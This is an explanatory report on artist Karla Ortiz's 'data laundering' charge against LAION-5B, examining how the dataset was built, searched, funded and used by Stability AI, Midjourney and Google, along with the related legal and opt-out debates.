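# Karla Ortiz's "data laundering" charge against LAION-5B and the companies that used it

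## What Karla Ortiz said, and where "data laundering" comes from

Karla Ortiz is a concept artist, which means she paints what the characters, costumes and places in a film or game might look like before anyone builds them. She is from Puerto Rico and has worked for Marvel Studios, the video-game company Ubisoft and the fantasy-game publisher Wizards of the Coast, according to AFP's *Artist Karla Ortiz sees AI 'identity theft', not promise* (2023). She also sits on the board of the Concept Art Association, which advocates for artists in entertainment.

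Since 2022 Ortiz has accused companies that sell AI image generators of "data laundering", by which she means obtaining artists' work without asking, through datasets that nonprofits or academics had gathered in the name of research. Her main example is LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion image links with captions, which the German nonprofit LAION gathered from the web and released in 2022. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, helped fund the dataset, and Ortiz says that both Stability AI and its competitor Midjourney used it commercially.

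The phrase "data laundering" comes from Andy Baio, a technologist who writes the blog Waxy. Ortiz credits him, but she sometimes claims more than he did, and what she adds is the hardest part of the charge to prove.

### LAION-5B and the training of image generators

Each entry in LAION-5B consists of an image's web address and text that accompanied the image online, but not the image itself. According to *LAION Roars*, a short history of the dataset, LAION's team scored each pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image and a text match, and kept the pairs that scored high enough. The links led to online shops, news sites and US government sites, and to Pinterest and DeviantArt, which host many artists' pictures.

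LAION-5B is a list of image addresses, though people often describe it as a collection of images, as Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* does. That description does no harm for most purposes, but the difference matters for the laundering charge because the copying happens in two rounds. LAION had to download each picture, at least briefly, to score it. Anyone who later trains a model from the list has to download the pictures again from their original addresses. The two rounds may involve different parties in different countries, and a rule that permits LAION's copying does not automatically permit a company's.

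(In December 2023 LAION announced that it was temporarily taking its datasets down for safety checks. Researchers at Stanford had just identified more than 1,000 images in LAION-5B as child sexual abuse material, as Knowing Machines recounts.)

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. To train one, engineers add random noise to a captioned picture and have a neural network estimate that noise, using the caption as a clue. They then adjust the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the difference between the estimate and the real noise. After a very large number of repetitions with different pictures and captions, the network can generate new pictures. It starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a user's text (the prompt), until a picture remains.

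The finished model consists of those adjusted numbers. Ogbogu Kalu, a student who had adapted Stable Diffusion to imitate one illustrator, told Baio in an interview for Waxy's *Invasive Diffusion* (2022) that over 100 terabytes of images had gone into a 4-gigabyte model. The output still depends heavily on those images. Baio wrote in the same article that a diffusion model cannot render subjects and styles that were rare in its training data, and that Stable Diffusion failed when he asked it for portraits of himself. An artist's name works well as a prompt because enough of that artist's work appeared near the name in the data. According to *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023), users of three image generators had put the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski into prompts about 400,000 times by December 2022, on a low estimate.

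### Research exemptions and fair use

Copying a picture normally requires the copyright owner's permission, but some countries exempt researchers who meet certain conditions. The EU has such an exemption for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text, images or data. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, described it at a US Senate hearing in July 2023, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024). He explained that commercial users in the EU may also mine works unless the owner has opted out, while researchers at proper research institutions may do so even if the owner objects. The researchers' privilege is therefore real, but narrower than the phrase "exemption for research" suggests.

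The United States relies instead on fair use, a defence to copyright infringement that courts decide case by case. They weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of it the user took; and the effect on the market for it. A non-commercial research purpose helps a defendant, but whether the use is commercial does not settle the matter by itself. Sag told the senators that training AI on copyrighted works is usually fair use, while Ortiz, testifying at the same hearing, called it illegal.

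### Baio's essay

Baio published "AI Data Laundering: How Academic and Nonprofit Researchers Shield Tech Companies from Accountability" on his own site, Waxy, on 30 September 2022. The day before, Meta had announced Make-A-Video, a system that generates video from text, and Baio opened with its training data. Part of that data was WebVid-10M, a set of 10.7 million video clips. The programmer Simon Willison had built a tool for browsing the set and found that every clip came from the stock-footage company Shutterstock, with the watermarks still visible. Meta had also used 10 million clips from a larger set that Microsoft Research Asia had assembled from more than 3 million YouTube videos.

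Baio described a pattern in which researchers at a university or nonprofit collect material from the web, and sometimes train a model on it as well. A company pays for this work, or simply uses the result, and builds something of its own from it. When somebody objects to the collecting, the questions of liability stay with the researchers, who have nothing to sell. In a passage that Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022) highlighted two days later, Baio wrote that outsourcing the collecting and training to non-commercial bodies lets corporations avoid accountability and potential legal liability.

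Half of the Make-A-Video example fits this pattern badly, because Microsoft Research Asia is part of a company. Baio's other example, MegaFace, fits better. Researchers at the University of Washington assembled that dataset of faces from photographs people had posted on Flickr, and companies then used it to develop facial recognition. MegaFace predates the current image generators by years, so the practice did not begin with them.

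Baio did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. He called it unclear whether training on copyrighted material infringes copyright, and added only that infringement is "a harder case to make" if the collecting and training happened in a non-commercial setting. He also wrote about effects, saying that outsourcing "allows" corporations to avoid liability. When he returned to the subject on Waxy that November, he wrote that data laundering "shields corporations like Stability AI from accountability". An arrangement can have that effect even if nobody set it up for that purpose. But the word "laundering" suggests intent, because money laundering is deliberate, and the phrase still carried that suggestion when Ortiz took it up.

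### Ortiz's versions of the charge

Ortiz had objected to the datasets before she got the term "data laundering" from Baio. According to her written testimony, in April 2022 she came across a website of AI images that imitated named artists. Some of the artists were her friends, and none of those she contacted had heard of the site. That August and September she looked into the larger image generators and concluded that their makers had trained them on almost all of her work. She took this to the Concept Art Association, which held its first town hall on the subject in about early September, as she later told Disconnect, a technology newsletter. Her complaint then was about consent, credit and payment. Baio's essay added an account of how companies could come to use the work of people who had never dealt with them.

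On 18 November 2022 she put the two together in a Twitter thread that replied to Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the technology magazine *WIRED*, and linked to Baio's essay. Neither Kelly nor the magazine appears to have replied to her about this. Kelly kept to his view in public. In a radio interview that went online on 30 November, KERA's *Why AI won't put artists out of work* (2022), he said artists should embrace the technology and not fear it, though he may have recorded it before the thread. *WIRED* ran his essay *Engines of Wow* in its February 2023 issue, under the claim that generative AI "can now make better art than most humans".

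The written testimony, dated 7 July 2023, is the most careful version of Ortiz's charge. She told the Senate subcommittee on intellectual property that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney use a dataset from LAION, which she called "a non-profit itself funded by Stability AI", and that the dataset includes almost all of her fine art. "Data laundering" appears only in a footnote, where she credits Baio and defines the practice as the use of third parties to get at "data companies would normally not get access to". This is an odd description of LAION-5B, because its links lead to pages on the open web, which Stability AI could have scraped itself. A company might gain free labour or a better legal position from a nonprofit go-between, and Baio's essay was about the legal position. The footnote is attached to a sentence about medical records and other private material, which may explain the wording.

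Five days later, on 12 July, Ortiz made a stronger charge in her spoken testimony. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, she told the senators that many AI companies rely on data laundering, having somebody else gather the data "under the pretext of research" and then putting it straight to commercial use. "Pretext" is a claim about intent, that research was never the real reason. Her verb for the first step, "outsources", also makes the company the instigator, since a company that merely found and used a finished dataset would not have outsourced anything. This version of the charge needs the most evidence but came with the least. She gave no example, and her spoken statement names neither LAION nor Stability AI. However, witnesses had five minutes each and her longer text was already on file, so one should not read too much into the omission.

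In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Karla Ortiz* (2023), Senator Thom Tillis, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked which foreign policies the United States should copy or avoid. Ortiz replied in writing that it should not adopt any counterpart to the EU's text-and-data-mining exemption, arguing that for-profit companies already abuse that exemption through data laundering. This is the closest she comes to naming the legal mechanism, and it ties her charge to European law. Her answer to a question about record-keeping weakens her case. She wrote that as late as 2022 AI companies tended to see their work as rooted in "both commerce and research", and that they routinely disclosed their training datasets to help the field advance. LAION-5B came out that year. If companies then sincerely saw their work as partly research, "pretext" is the wrong word for at least some of them.

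(Ortiz also uses "launder" more loosely in these documents, once for a model that ingests copyrighted work and once for a user who claims copyright in what a model produces. Neither is data laundering in Baio's sense.)

In her testimony, Ortiz asks Congress to empower existing agencies to regulate training data. She lists closing "research to commercial" loopholes among the things they might do, but doesn't say what the loopholes are. Congress cannot amend the EU's exemption, and Ortiz told Tillis that fair use "suffices" for any AI company devoted to research, so she is probably asking Congress not to create an exemption and not to let a company use a researcher's fair-use argument.

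Her other demands would apply no matter who had gathered the data. She wants companies to disclose what they train on and to use a work only after its maker has opted in. She also wants artists to have a right to sue for statutory damages. In the Disconnect interview, from about early 2024, she most emphasised "algorithmic disgorgement", the destruction of models and datasets built on ill-gotten data. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered this in earlier cases. Ortiz makes that argument without using the phrase "data laundering".

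### How others took up the charge

Other artists were using the idea within weeks of the thread. In December 2022 the Concept Art Association opened an online fundraiser to pay for a lobbyist in Washington. Its appeal, *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies*, does not contain the phrase "data laundering" either, but it makes the accusation that LAION-5B was "originally created on the pretext of" research, and that Midjourney, Stability AI and Prisma AI (maker of the portrait app Lensa) then used such research datasets for profit. The association later revised parts of the text, but if that wording is original, the claim about intent is seven months older than Ortiz's Senate statement. The fundraiser raised $285,560 from 5,191 donors. It also brought the charge to Congress, since the association credits its talks with Senator Chris Coons, who chaired the subcommittee, for Ortiz's invitation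 to testify.

A video-game concept artist made the same case in the trade publication AI Business on 14 December 2022. The essay, *Rage Against the (Text-to-Image AI) Machine*, has a section on data "laundering" and describes LAION as a nonprofit through which companies pass data "to avoid legal penalties". The artist drops Baio's caution and states as fact that LAION's nonprofit status allows it to collect copyrighted material for research. The essay also extends the charge to OpenAI because a nonprofit parent controlled its profit-making arm, which is a stretch, since owning a company is different from gathering data that other companies then use. Ortiz and the artist Steven Zapata also discussed the subject for the art-teaching site Proko, in a segment of *AI Ethics, Artists, and What You Can Do About It* titled "Data Laundering" that runs for more than nine minutes.

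No senator at the hearing took up the term "data laundering". They asked about opt-outs, payment, and a federal right of publicity, which would let people control commercial use of their name and likeness. Coons asked Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, whether the company paid the owners of the works it trained on, and Mazie Hirono asked whether it had their consent. Nobody asked who had gathered the images or on what legal basis. Brooks did not name LAION, but his replies left an opening for that question. In a single answer, he said that "we collected" from online data and then referred to "the dataset that was compiled", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

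### Four claims inside one charge

Ortiz's charge runs together several claims that could be true or false independently of one another:

1. Artists' works are in LAION-5B.
2. Companies helped to fund the dataset and used it commercially.
3. The research label gave those companies legal cover.
4. That cover was the purpose of the arrangement.

It is easiest to check whether an artist's works are in the dataset, because the list was public and several search tools exist for it. But finding a painting in LAION-5B doesn't by itself show that Stable Diffusion was trained on it. Brooks told the senators that Stability AI filtered a dataset of 5 billion images and trained the model on a subset of 2 billion.

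Funding and use are, or should be, matters of public record. But "fund" can mean anything from giving a small amount to a project already under way to commissioning the project. Only something close to a commission would justify saying that a company "outsourced" its data collection.

Whether companies gained legal cover from a nonprofit is a question for lawyers, and there are two reasons they might not have. If Sag is right that training is usually fair use, a company in the United States has little need for that cover. And if a research exemption protects only the researchers' own copying, it doesn't protect a company that downloads the pictures again. The charge is strongest where a company's own collecting would probably be unlawful but a court would let it benefit from someone else's research status. In 2022 Baio thought this was possible but did not claim to know.

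The claim about purpose depends on what people at the companies or at LAION intended, and Ortiz has offered little direct evidence of that. Her best evidence is a warning she quotes from Stability AI's September 2022 announcement of its music generator, Dance Diffusion. The company said that releasing a model trained on copyrighted data "could potentially result in legal issues". According to AI Business, Dance Diffusion's developers used only copyright-free and volunteered recordings. So Stability AI knew of the legal risk and took care where the owners were record labels. That is awkward for the company, but it doesn't show that Stability AI set up or paid for a nonprofit to escape the risk. The openness of the dataset also counts against the claim, at least a little. People who launder money hide where it came from, but LAION published the address of every picture, which let Ortiz and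 other artists find their work there.

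## What artists found when they searched the dataset

LAION-5B consists of enormous files that few artists could download or search. By mid-September 2022, they had three public search tools. The tools cover different amounts of the dataset and search it in different ways, so the same result can mean more in one than in another.

### Three search tools

Romain Beaumont, a member of LAION, built the tool Ortiz linked to, a web page for a program named clip-retrieval. The program runs a similarity search, ranking the dataset's images by how closely they match a phrase or an uploaded picture. It relies on CLIP, the OpenAI model LAION had used to score its image-text pairs. CLIP converts any picture or phrase into a list of numbers, and OpenAI trained it so that a picture and a good description of it receive similar lists.

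Beaumont's program ran CLIP over the dataset in advance and stored the resulting lists in an index, according to Replicate's *Automating image collection*. A user's query gets a list of its own, q, and the program looks for the stored lists, x, that lie closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, x) = (q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + … + q₇₆₈x₇₆₈) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖)

Dividing by ‖q‖ and ‖x‖, the lengths of the two lists as vectors, makes the score depend only on their directions. Two identical pictures score 1, and unrelated pictures score much lower. The program then shows the nearest images with their captions, addresses and scores.

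A search like this always returns something, and the results for an artist's name may include other people's pictures that CLIP places near that name, so somebody still has to recognise the work. The program can also miss pictures. PyPI's *clip retrieval*, the documentation for programmers, gives a default of 40 results per query, and the default settings leave out duplicates, violent images and images that a filter has marked as unsafe. A painter of nudes or battle scenes could easily get no match for a picture that was in the dataset.

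Andy Baio and Simon Willison built the second tool in late August 2022, a month before Baio wrote about data laundering. Willison (2022) explained in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* that they chose a sample small enough to host cheaply. It held 12,096,835 images, all with a high "aesthetic score", which is a computer's estimate of how attractive people would find a picture. Their tool searched captions for keywords and did not compare images, so it was cruder than Beaumont's page, but it could give exact counts.

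The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst launched the third, *Have I Been Trained?*, through their organisation Spawning. Herndon announced it on 14 September 2022 in a tweet, which DesignTAXI's *New Website Tells You If Your Images Have Been Fed* reproduced. The site ran on clip-retrieval, with a friendlier design, so finding a picture on both sites does not confirm the result independently. It mainly added a way for artists to register whether they wanted companies to train on their work.

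### What Ortiz and others found

Ortiz had found her work in the dataset by 16 September 2022, when MIT Technology Review mentioned it in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022). Have I Been Trained had launched only two days earlier, so she had probably used one of the other tools. She later told Disconnect that she spent several afternoons looking up one artist after another and found the same thing each time: "there they are in the dataset."

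In *AI and Copyright*, her written testimony to the Senate, Ortiz (2023) wrote that LAION's data "includes almost all of my fine art work" and almost all the work of her peers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, she went further at the hearing, speaking of almost all her work, "both personal and commercial", and of the work of hundreds of thousands of artists.

While the tools were online, anyone could check whether a given painting by Ortiz was in LAION-5B. Her claim that "almost all" of her works were included is harder to check, because that takes a full list of them, and her testimony includes neither a list nor a count. The figure of hundreds of thousands of artists is too large to have come from a few afternoons of searching, so it must be an extrapolation, though not an unreasonable one for a dataset of this size.

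Baio's counts are better documented. He ran the names of more than 1,800 artists through the 12 million captions, and Thomas Kinkade, the American painter of glowing cottages, came first with 9,268. Only three of the top 25 were still alive. One of them was Steve Henderson, whose wife and manager, Carolyn Henderson, told MIT Technology Review that she had asked Stability AI to remove his work and had received no reply. The count was open to checking, since Christoph Schuhmann of LAION had published the underlying file, but the unanswered email rests on her word. (Steve Henderson is also a common name, and some of those captions may refer to somebody else.)

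Herndon's work is in the dataset too, and the explanation on Have I Been Trained used one of her entries as its example. The entry linked to the cover of her album *Platform* on a music site, rather than on a page of hers, with the caption "Platform mp3 Album by Holly Herndon". Artists' work often got into LAION-5B this way, through copies that other people had put online. Pinterest alone supplied more than a million of the images in Baio's sample.

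### What a match proves

A match shows that LAION-5B contains a link to the picture, but not that a company downloaded the picture and trained a particular model on it. Press reports tended to overlook this distinction. For example, The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable* listed OpenAI's DALL-E 2 among the systems that had learned from LAION-5B, although OpenAI had never released that model's training data.

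Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the senators that people could type a name or an image's address into a website and see whether the work "has appeared in the training dataset". But he had just explained that Stability AI filtered 5 billion images down to 2 billion before training Stable Diffusion. Have I Been Trained searched all 5 billion, so a match didn't show that Stability AI had trained on the image. LAION's *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* (2023) more precisely described what users could search as a "superset" of the data behind Stable Diffusion 2.

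Stability AI's training subset, the part of LAION-5B left after filtering, held 2 billion images, or about 2 in 5. They were not picked at random, so a picture's chance of being included depended on the filters. Brooks mentioned filters for content, bias and quality, but the biggest cut seems to have been by language. According to LAION's announcement, 2.3 billion of the captions are in English and 2.2 billion are in other languages. The remaining billion have no clear language, for instance because they consist of a name. Willison reports that Stable Diffusion's developers trained it mainly on the English part, which is probably where Brooks's 2 billion comes from.

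A painting was therefore very likely to be in the training subset if its caption was in English, but probably not if the caption was in Polish. A caption containing only the artist's name might also have kept a picture out. Excluded pictures could still have been used in training, because the developers also took 170 million high-resolution images from the whole dataset. Later rounds of training concentrated on about 600 million images with good aesthetic scores and no likely watermark. Professional paintings should score well, but many artists watermark their portfolios.

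For a US-based artist like Ortiz, the chance that any one picture found in the dataset was also in the training subset is probably well above 2 in 5, but nobody can calculate it without looking up that picture's caption and scores. A match in Baio and Willison's browser is stronger evidence because its whole sample came from the training subset, even though it covered only about 0.5% of the images.

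A name search can also miss an artist's work, because it finds only pictures whose captions name the artist, and people who repost art often leave the name out. Baio found only 15 captions that mentioned Greg Rutkowski, whose name was already among the most popular prompts, and 73 that mentioned the illustrator James Gurney. The sample was also not random, so these counts should not be scaled up to the full dataset. The filmmaker Kate Stonehill had the same problem when looking up a group of artists by name. In *Dataset Dialogues*, Stonehill notes that searching for specific artworks would have given different results, and that a fairly generic name made genuine matches harder to find. Artists can avoid the problem by searching with the picture itself, but they have to upload each work separately.

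### Copies in a model's output

Ortiz also cited *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), in which Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues looked for copies of training images in Stable Diffusion's output. They had the model generate one picture from each of 9,000 captions, taken from the same 12 million images that Baio and Willison had used. They then compared the results with all 12 million originals using copy-detection software. About 1.88% of the generated pictures, or roughly 170, were similar enough to an original to count as copying at least part of it.

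A model's close copy of an unusual picture is a different kind of evidence from a search result. It means the developers almost certainly trained the model on that picture, whatever filters they used.

The 1.88% is probably an underestimate for the prompts in the study, because the researchers could not detect copies of images outside their sample. Ortiz notes this in a footnote, though she puts the sample at less than 0.06% of the training data, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. In her testimony, she also cites a rough calculation by the artist Christopher Bretz, who applied the 1.88% to the portrait app Lensa and got 23.5 million possible near-copies. That estimate is much less reliable, because the study's prompts were captions from the training data, whereas Lensa's users uploaded photographs of themselves. Bretz warned that this difference might skew the result.

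The study tested an early version of Stable Diffusion, and later work suggests that near-exact copying was rare. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues selected the 350,000 images that occurred most often in the training data, generated 500 pictures from each caption, and recovered only about 100 near-exact copies. Their test was much stricter, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But they had looked where copying was most likely, at pictures that appear in the data many times, and most artists' work doesn't appear that often. An artist who fails to get a copy out of the model has therefore learned very little about whether the developers used the work.

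### Opt-outs

Spawning intended its search site to lead to opt-outs, under which a company may use a work until its maker objects. In December 2022 Stability AI agreed to honor artists' requests from the site when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. Dryhurst said artists had "around a couple of weeks" to opt out, according to MIT Technology Review's *Artists can now opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion* (2022). Spawning later announced that 78 million works had been opted out, according to HOLO's *78 Million Artworks Removed from AI Training, Artist-Activist Group Says*. In July 2023 Brooks told the senators that Stability AI had received requests covering more than 160 million images.

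The 160 million images equal only about 7% of the 2.3 billion with English captions, and some may not have been among those. When the total was 80 million, the newsletter AI Snake Oil argued that far more images would have stayed out if developers had needed to ask first. It pointed out that many artists did not know about the training, and that those who did had to upload their images one at a time.

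Ortiz rejects opt-outs altogether, partly because she sees no practical way to remove an image's influence from a trained model. She told the Senate that "unlearning" techniques were hopelessly expensive for large models and that the only reliable remedy was to destroy the model and start again. When Senator Alex Padilla asked Brooks how a system could unlearn a picture, Brooks more or less conceded the point about existing models. He said that Stability AI applied opt-out requests when it trained a new model, but that some of its releases were only adjusted versions of older models and might keep what those had learned. Stability AI had also released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download, so it could not recall the copies already in circulation.

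Saying that a model "cannot forget" was still a slight overstatement. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Rohit Gandikota and colleagues adjusted Stable Diffusion so that it largely stopped imitating particular artists when a prompt named them. However, Minh Pham and colleagues showed in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) that carefully constructed inputs could bring erased material back, which suggests that such methods hide what a model has learned more than they remove it.

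Her other objection is that opt-outs put the burden on artists. She told Disconnect that there were already hundreds of image models, and that an artist would have to check each one again after every update. Some artists don't know the language or the technology, and some are not online at all. Others will miss the deadline, or never learn that a stranger has uploaded their work. In her view, this means every artist in the world is "automatically opted in". She therefore demands an opt-in system, with an exception for work in the public domain.

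Xataka On's *‘Have I Been Trained?’ Is a Site That Helps You Find Out* describes a later version of the site that lets users look up a whole web domain at once. This helps artists whose pictures are all on one website, but it doesn't cover copies elsewhere, such as Herndon's album cover. LAION-5B was also unusual in that artists could search it, and an opt-out is of little use if a company keeps its training data secret. Jeffrey Harleston, the general counsel of Universal Music Group, said at the hearing that artists can hardly withdraw their work if nobody tells them that a company has it.

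### Searching the dataset now

Artists lost much of their ability to search the dataset when LAION withdrew its datasets in December 2023. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that the Stanford researchers whose findings prompted the withdrawal had flagged 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse, including some that had not been externally confirmed. Willison's page has carried a notice since 20 December that the browser is no longer available. Beaumont's page depended on an index that LAION hosted and appears to have stopped working for LAION-5B at about the same time.

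In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset, Re-LAION-5B, which has about 5.5 billion links. LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched lists of known or suspected abuse material. Anyone with enough storage and technical skill can build a search index for it, but most artists can't. Have I Been Trained has stayed in operation, and *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a profile of the service, lists a new feature from September 2025. It is unclear which version of LAION's data the site now covers, so a picture that doesn't turn up there today may still have been in the dataset that Ortiz searched in 2022.

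## Who paid for LAION-5B, who used it, and how they replied

Ortiz's claim that companies helped fund LAION-5B and then used it commercially is true of Stability AI. Midjourney probably trained on LAION's data too, but there is no sign that it paid for any of the work. Google used an older LAION dataset for a model it decided not to release.

### How LAION made the dataset

Christoph Schuhmann, a high-school teacher in Hamburg, helped found LAION in 2021, soon after OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E. He had met his co-founders on the chat platform Discord, and they opened their own server that March, according to *LAION Roars*. In a Bloomberg interview that Gulf News carried in spring 2023, Schuhmann said DALL-E had made him worry that one, two or three companies would control the technology. OpenAI had trained its CLIP model on 400 million captioned images but had not released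 them, so LAION set out to build a public dataset of the same size.

Schuhmann announced the result, LAION-400M, on 20 August 2021 in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*. The post named two sponsors, doodlebot.ai and Gentec Data, and did not list Stability AI or its founder, Emad Mostaque. It also asked readers for cash or computing time so that LAION could go on to "1 billion pairs, 2 billion pairs and so on". LAION was therefore publicly planning a much larger dataset before Stability AI appears in any record of its funding.

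LAION began work on LAION-5B almost at once and filtered the data between September 2021 and January 2022, according to its October 2022 paper on the dataset. The team started with about 50 billion images listed in Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of the web, and used some 300 small rented servers to download them. Filtering removed around 90% of the images. LAION published the remaining links on 31 March 2022, and Stable Diffusion came out that August.

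(Ortiz and other artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney and two other companies, and their *First Amended Complaint* (2023) dates the release of LAION-5B to October 2022. That is when the paper appeared. If it had been the dataset's release date, Stable Diffusion would have come out first.)

### Who paid for it

LAION's posts and paper, together with Schuhmann's interview, identify these supporters:

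| Supporter | What it gave | When |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | Crowdfunding, total unknown | 2021 |
| doodlebot.ai | Sponsorship of LAION-400M, then computing for LAION-5B | By August 2021, then by March 2022 |
| Gentec Data | Sponsorship of LAION-400M | By August 2021 |
| Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets | A one-off donation of undisclosed size, then computing and hosting | From 2021 |
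| Mostaque and Stability AI | Computing worth $9,000 to $10,000, then further support of undisclosed size | By March 2022 |
| Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, a German research body | Time on a supercomputer at Jülich, for training models on LAION's data | By March 2022 |

*LAION Roars* reports a donation of $9,000 to $10,000, but Schuhmann described it to Bloomberg as access to cloud processors that "would normally have cost" that much. LAION got the access about four weeks after Mostaque first offered to help, and Schuhmann did not say that it was all Mostaque ever gave.

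Stability AI probably gave more than $10,000 to support LAION-5B, but nobody has published a total. In the October 2022 paper, LAION thanks Hugging Face and Stability AI for "continuous financial support", and in the attached datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origins, it lists both companies as sponsors. One step in preparing the search index took 32 high-end Nvidia processors a week, or about 5,400 processor-hours. At just under $2 per processor-hour, that step alone would have cost $10,000.

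Mostaque's accounts contradict each other. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, he called himself "the biggest backer of LAION" in March 2022 and wrote "I funded LAION" that August. After the artists sued, he said his company had neither influenced nor funded it. He may have exaggerated at first to promote his start-up, but the denial is harder to believe. LAION had no reason to thank a sponsor that had given nothing, and the lawsuit gave Mostaque a reason to deny the funding.

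His denial also covered CompVis, the research group at LMU Munich that developed the model behind Stable Diffusion. CompVis publicly thanked Stability AI for donating computing time, so the denial looks wrong here too. The company's support for LAION went toward gathering data and its support for CompVis toward training a model, so it had non-commercial partners at both stages of the pipeline Baio described. Robin Rombach, one of the CompVis researchers, later became an engineer at Stability AI and a member of LAION's team.

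### The warning and the licence

Ortiz has called LAION-5B a non-commercial dataset, which fairly describes LAION's advice. LAION wrote in the release post that it did not recommend the dataset for "creating ready-to-go industrial products". The datasheet has a stronger warning that "under no circumstance" should anyone put a model into production using the dataset as it stood.

LAION released the list under CC-BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse material, including for profit, as long as they credit the source. LAION wrote in its release post that this licence "poses no particular restriction". Creative Commons also offers a version that forbids commercial use, but LAION did not choose it. A company that trained on LAION-5B could therefore make money without breaking the licence. But the licence covered only the list, because LAION did not own the pictures, so it gave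 the company no permission from any artist.

The artists allege in their complaint that the companies acted "directly in contravention" of LAION's warning, which makes the warning sound like a condition of use. LAION's stated reasons for it were safety and bias. Nobody had checked the images by hand, and models trained on them might reinforce stereotypes. Those reasons would have applied equally if every picture had been in the public domain. LAION's team comes closer to a restriction in the datasheet, where they "authorize the dataset for purely academic endeavors". That line is hard to reconcile with the licence, and a company's lawyers would presumably have relied on the licence.

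LAION also did some things that made commercial use easier. It picked out a subset of images with high aesthetic scores. Buschek and Thorp argue in *Models All The Way Down*, the Knowing Machines investigation, that such subsets served the needs of consumer image generators. LAION also trained a watermark detector, because watermarked pictures cause trouble for anyone training a generator. Academic researchers wanted the subset and the detector too, so neither shows whom LAION was trying to help.

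### Stability AI, Midjourney and Google

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on images from LAION-5B, as Ben Brooks stated in his written answers to the Senate, *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks* (2023). The model was free, but it was the flagship product of a company seeking a $4 billion valuation in 2023, according to Gulf News. The same article says that Mostaque was keen to train his product on LAION's data when he offered to pay for computing, and that Stability AI hired two of LAION's researchers.

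"Outsourcing" is a partly fair word for this. Stability AI put resources into a dataset that its founder already meant to use. But the company did not start the project, and there is no evidence that it decided what went into the list. It also had no exclusive claim to the dataset, and its competitors could download it on the same day.

Midjourney has never been as open about its data. Its founder, David Holz, told Forbes in September 2022 that the training data was "just a big scrape of the Internet", according to Digital Camera World's *Midjourney founder basically admits to copyright breaching and artists are angry*. "We use the open data sets that are published and train across those," he said. He did not name LAION in that remark, but there were few other candidates. Among the public image-text datasets compared in LAION's paper, the largest that LAION had not made held about 100 million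 pairs, while LAION-5B had 2.3 billion with English captions.

Buschek and Thorp go further and state as fact that Midjourney trained partly on LAION-5B. They add that it then fine-tuned its model (trained it further, on a narrower selection) with 600 million of the images that had scored well for aesthetics. They give no source for either statement. The artists' complaint also alleges that Midjourney relied on LAION-5B, and The Art Newspaper's *Leaked names of 16000 artists used to train Midjourney AI* (2024) calls this central to the case against the company. Together with what Holz said, the allegation makes it very likely that Midjourney used LAION-5B, though it does not prove it.

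A California law now requires AI developers to describe their training data. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026) lists material from the public web and from "publicly accessible repositories", which could include LAION-5B and many other sources, but it does not mention LAION. According to the document, the company began collecting data in 2022 and relies on fair use for some copyrighted works.

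No known document shows Midjourney giving LAION money or computing time, and none of LAION's sponsor lists includes Midjourney, so "outsourcing" is the wrong word for what Midjourney did. If Midjourney used LAION-5B, it used a finished dataset that was available to anyone. Baio's essay covers that case, but Ortiz's spoken version of the charge to the Senate does not.

Google is the weakest of the three examples for Ortiz's charge. It has acknowledged using LAION's data for the image generators Imagen and Parti. Reporters usually don't specify which dataset, and *LAION Roars* mentions Imagen in the same sentence as LAION-5B. According to LAION's paper, Google trained Imagen on part of LAION-400M, the 2021 dataset that Stability AI is not known to have supported. Google presented Imagen as research in 2022 and withheld it because of the biases it had learned. Google has put later models named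 Imagen into products, but it is not publicly known whether those were trained on LAION's data.

Google had little need to outsource data collection, because its researchers had already assembled a private set of 6.6 billion image-text pairs, more than LAION-5B contains. The only personal link between Google and LAION, Romain Beaumont, is weak evidence that the company directed the nonprofit. He built LAION's search page, and the artists' complaint describes him as a Google engineer.

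### LAION's defence

Schuhmann defends LAION as a check on large companies. He argues that if only a few of them hold the data, outsiders can't compete or find out what data the companies train their models on. He told Bloomberg that nobody knew what OpenAI had used to train DALL-E 2, and that heavy regulation might leave only big corporations able to comply. He said he had turned down job offers from companies to stay independent and had made no money from LAION.

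The argument for openness is a good one for inspecting the data. It is weaker as an argument about power, because LAION could not open its data to small developers without also opening it to Google. It also doesn't resolve the complaint about consent. Gulf News reports that Schuhmann considers anything freely available online fair game. Abeba Birhane, a Mozilla Foundation researcher who has studied LAION's data, told Bloomberg that her field had a "sense of entitlement" about taking whatever was on the web without telling anyone.

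LAION's other defence is that it distributes links, not pictures. When a photographer demanded that it delete his images, LAION replied that it had nothing to delete, and its lawyers sent him a €979 invoice for making an unjustified claim, according to *LAION Roars*. LAION does accept requests to remove links. The datasheet also suggests asking the website that hosts a picture to take it down, which breaks the link but doesn't affect copies that companies have already downloaded.

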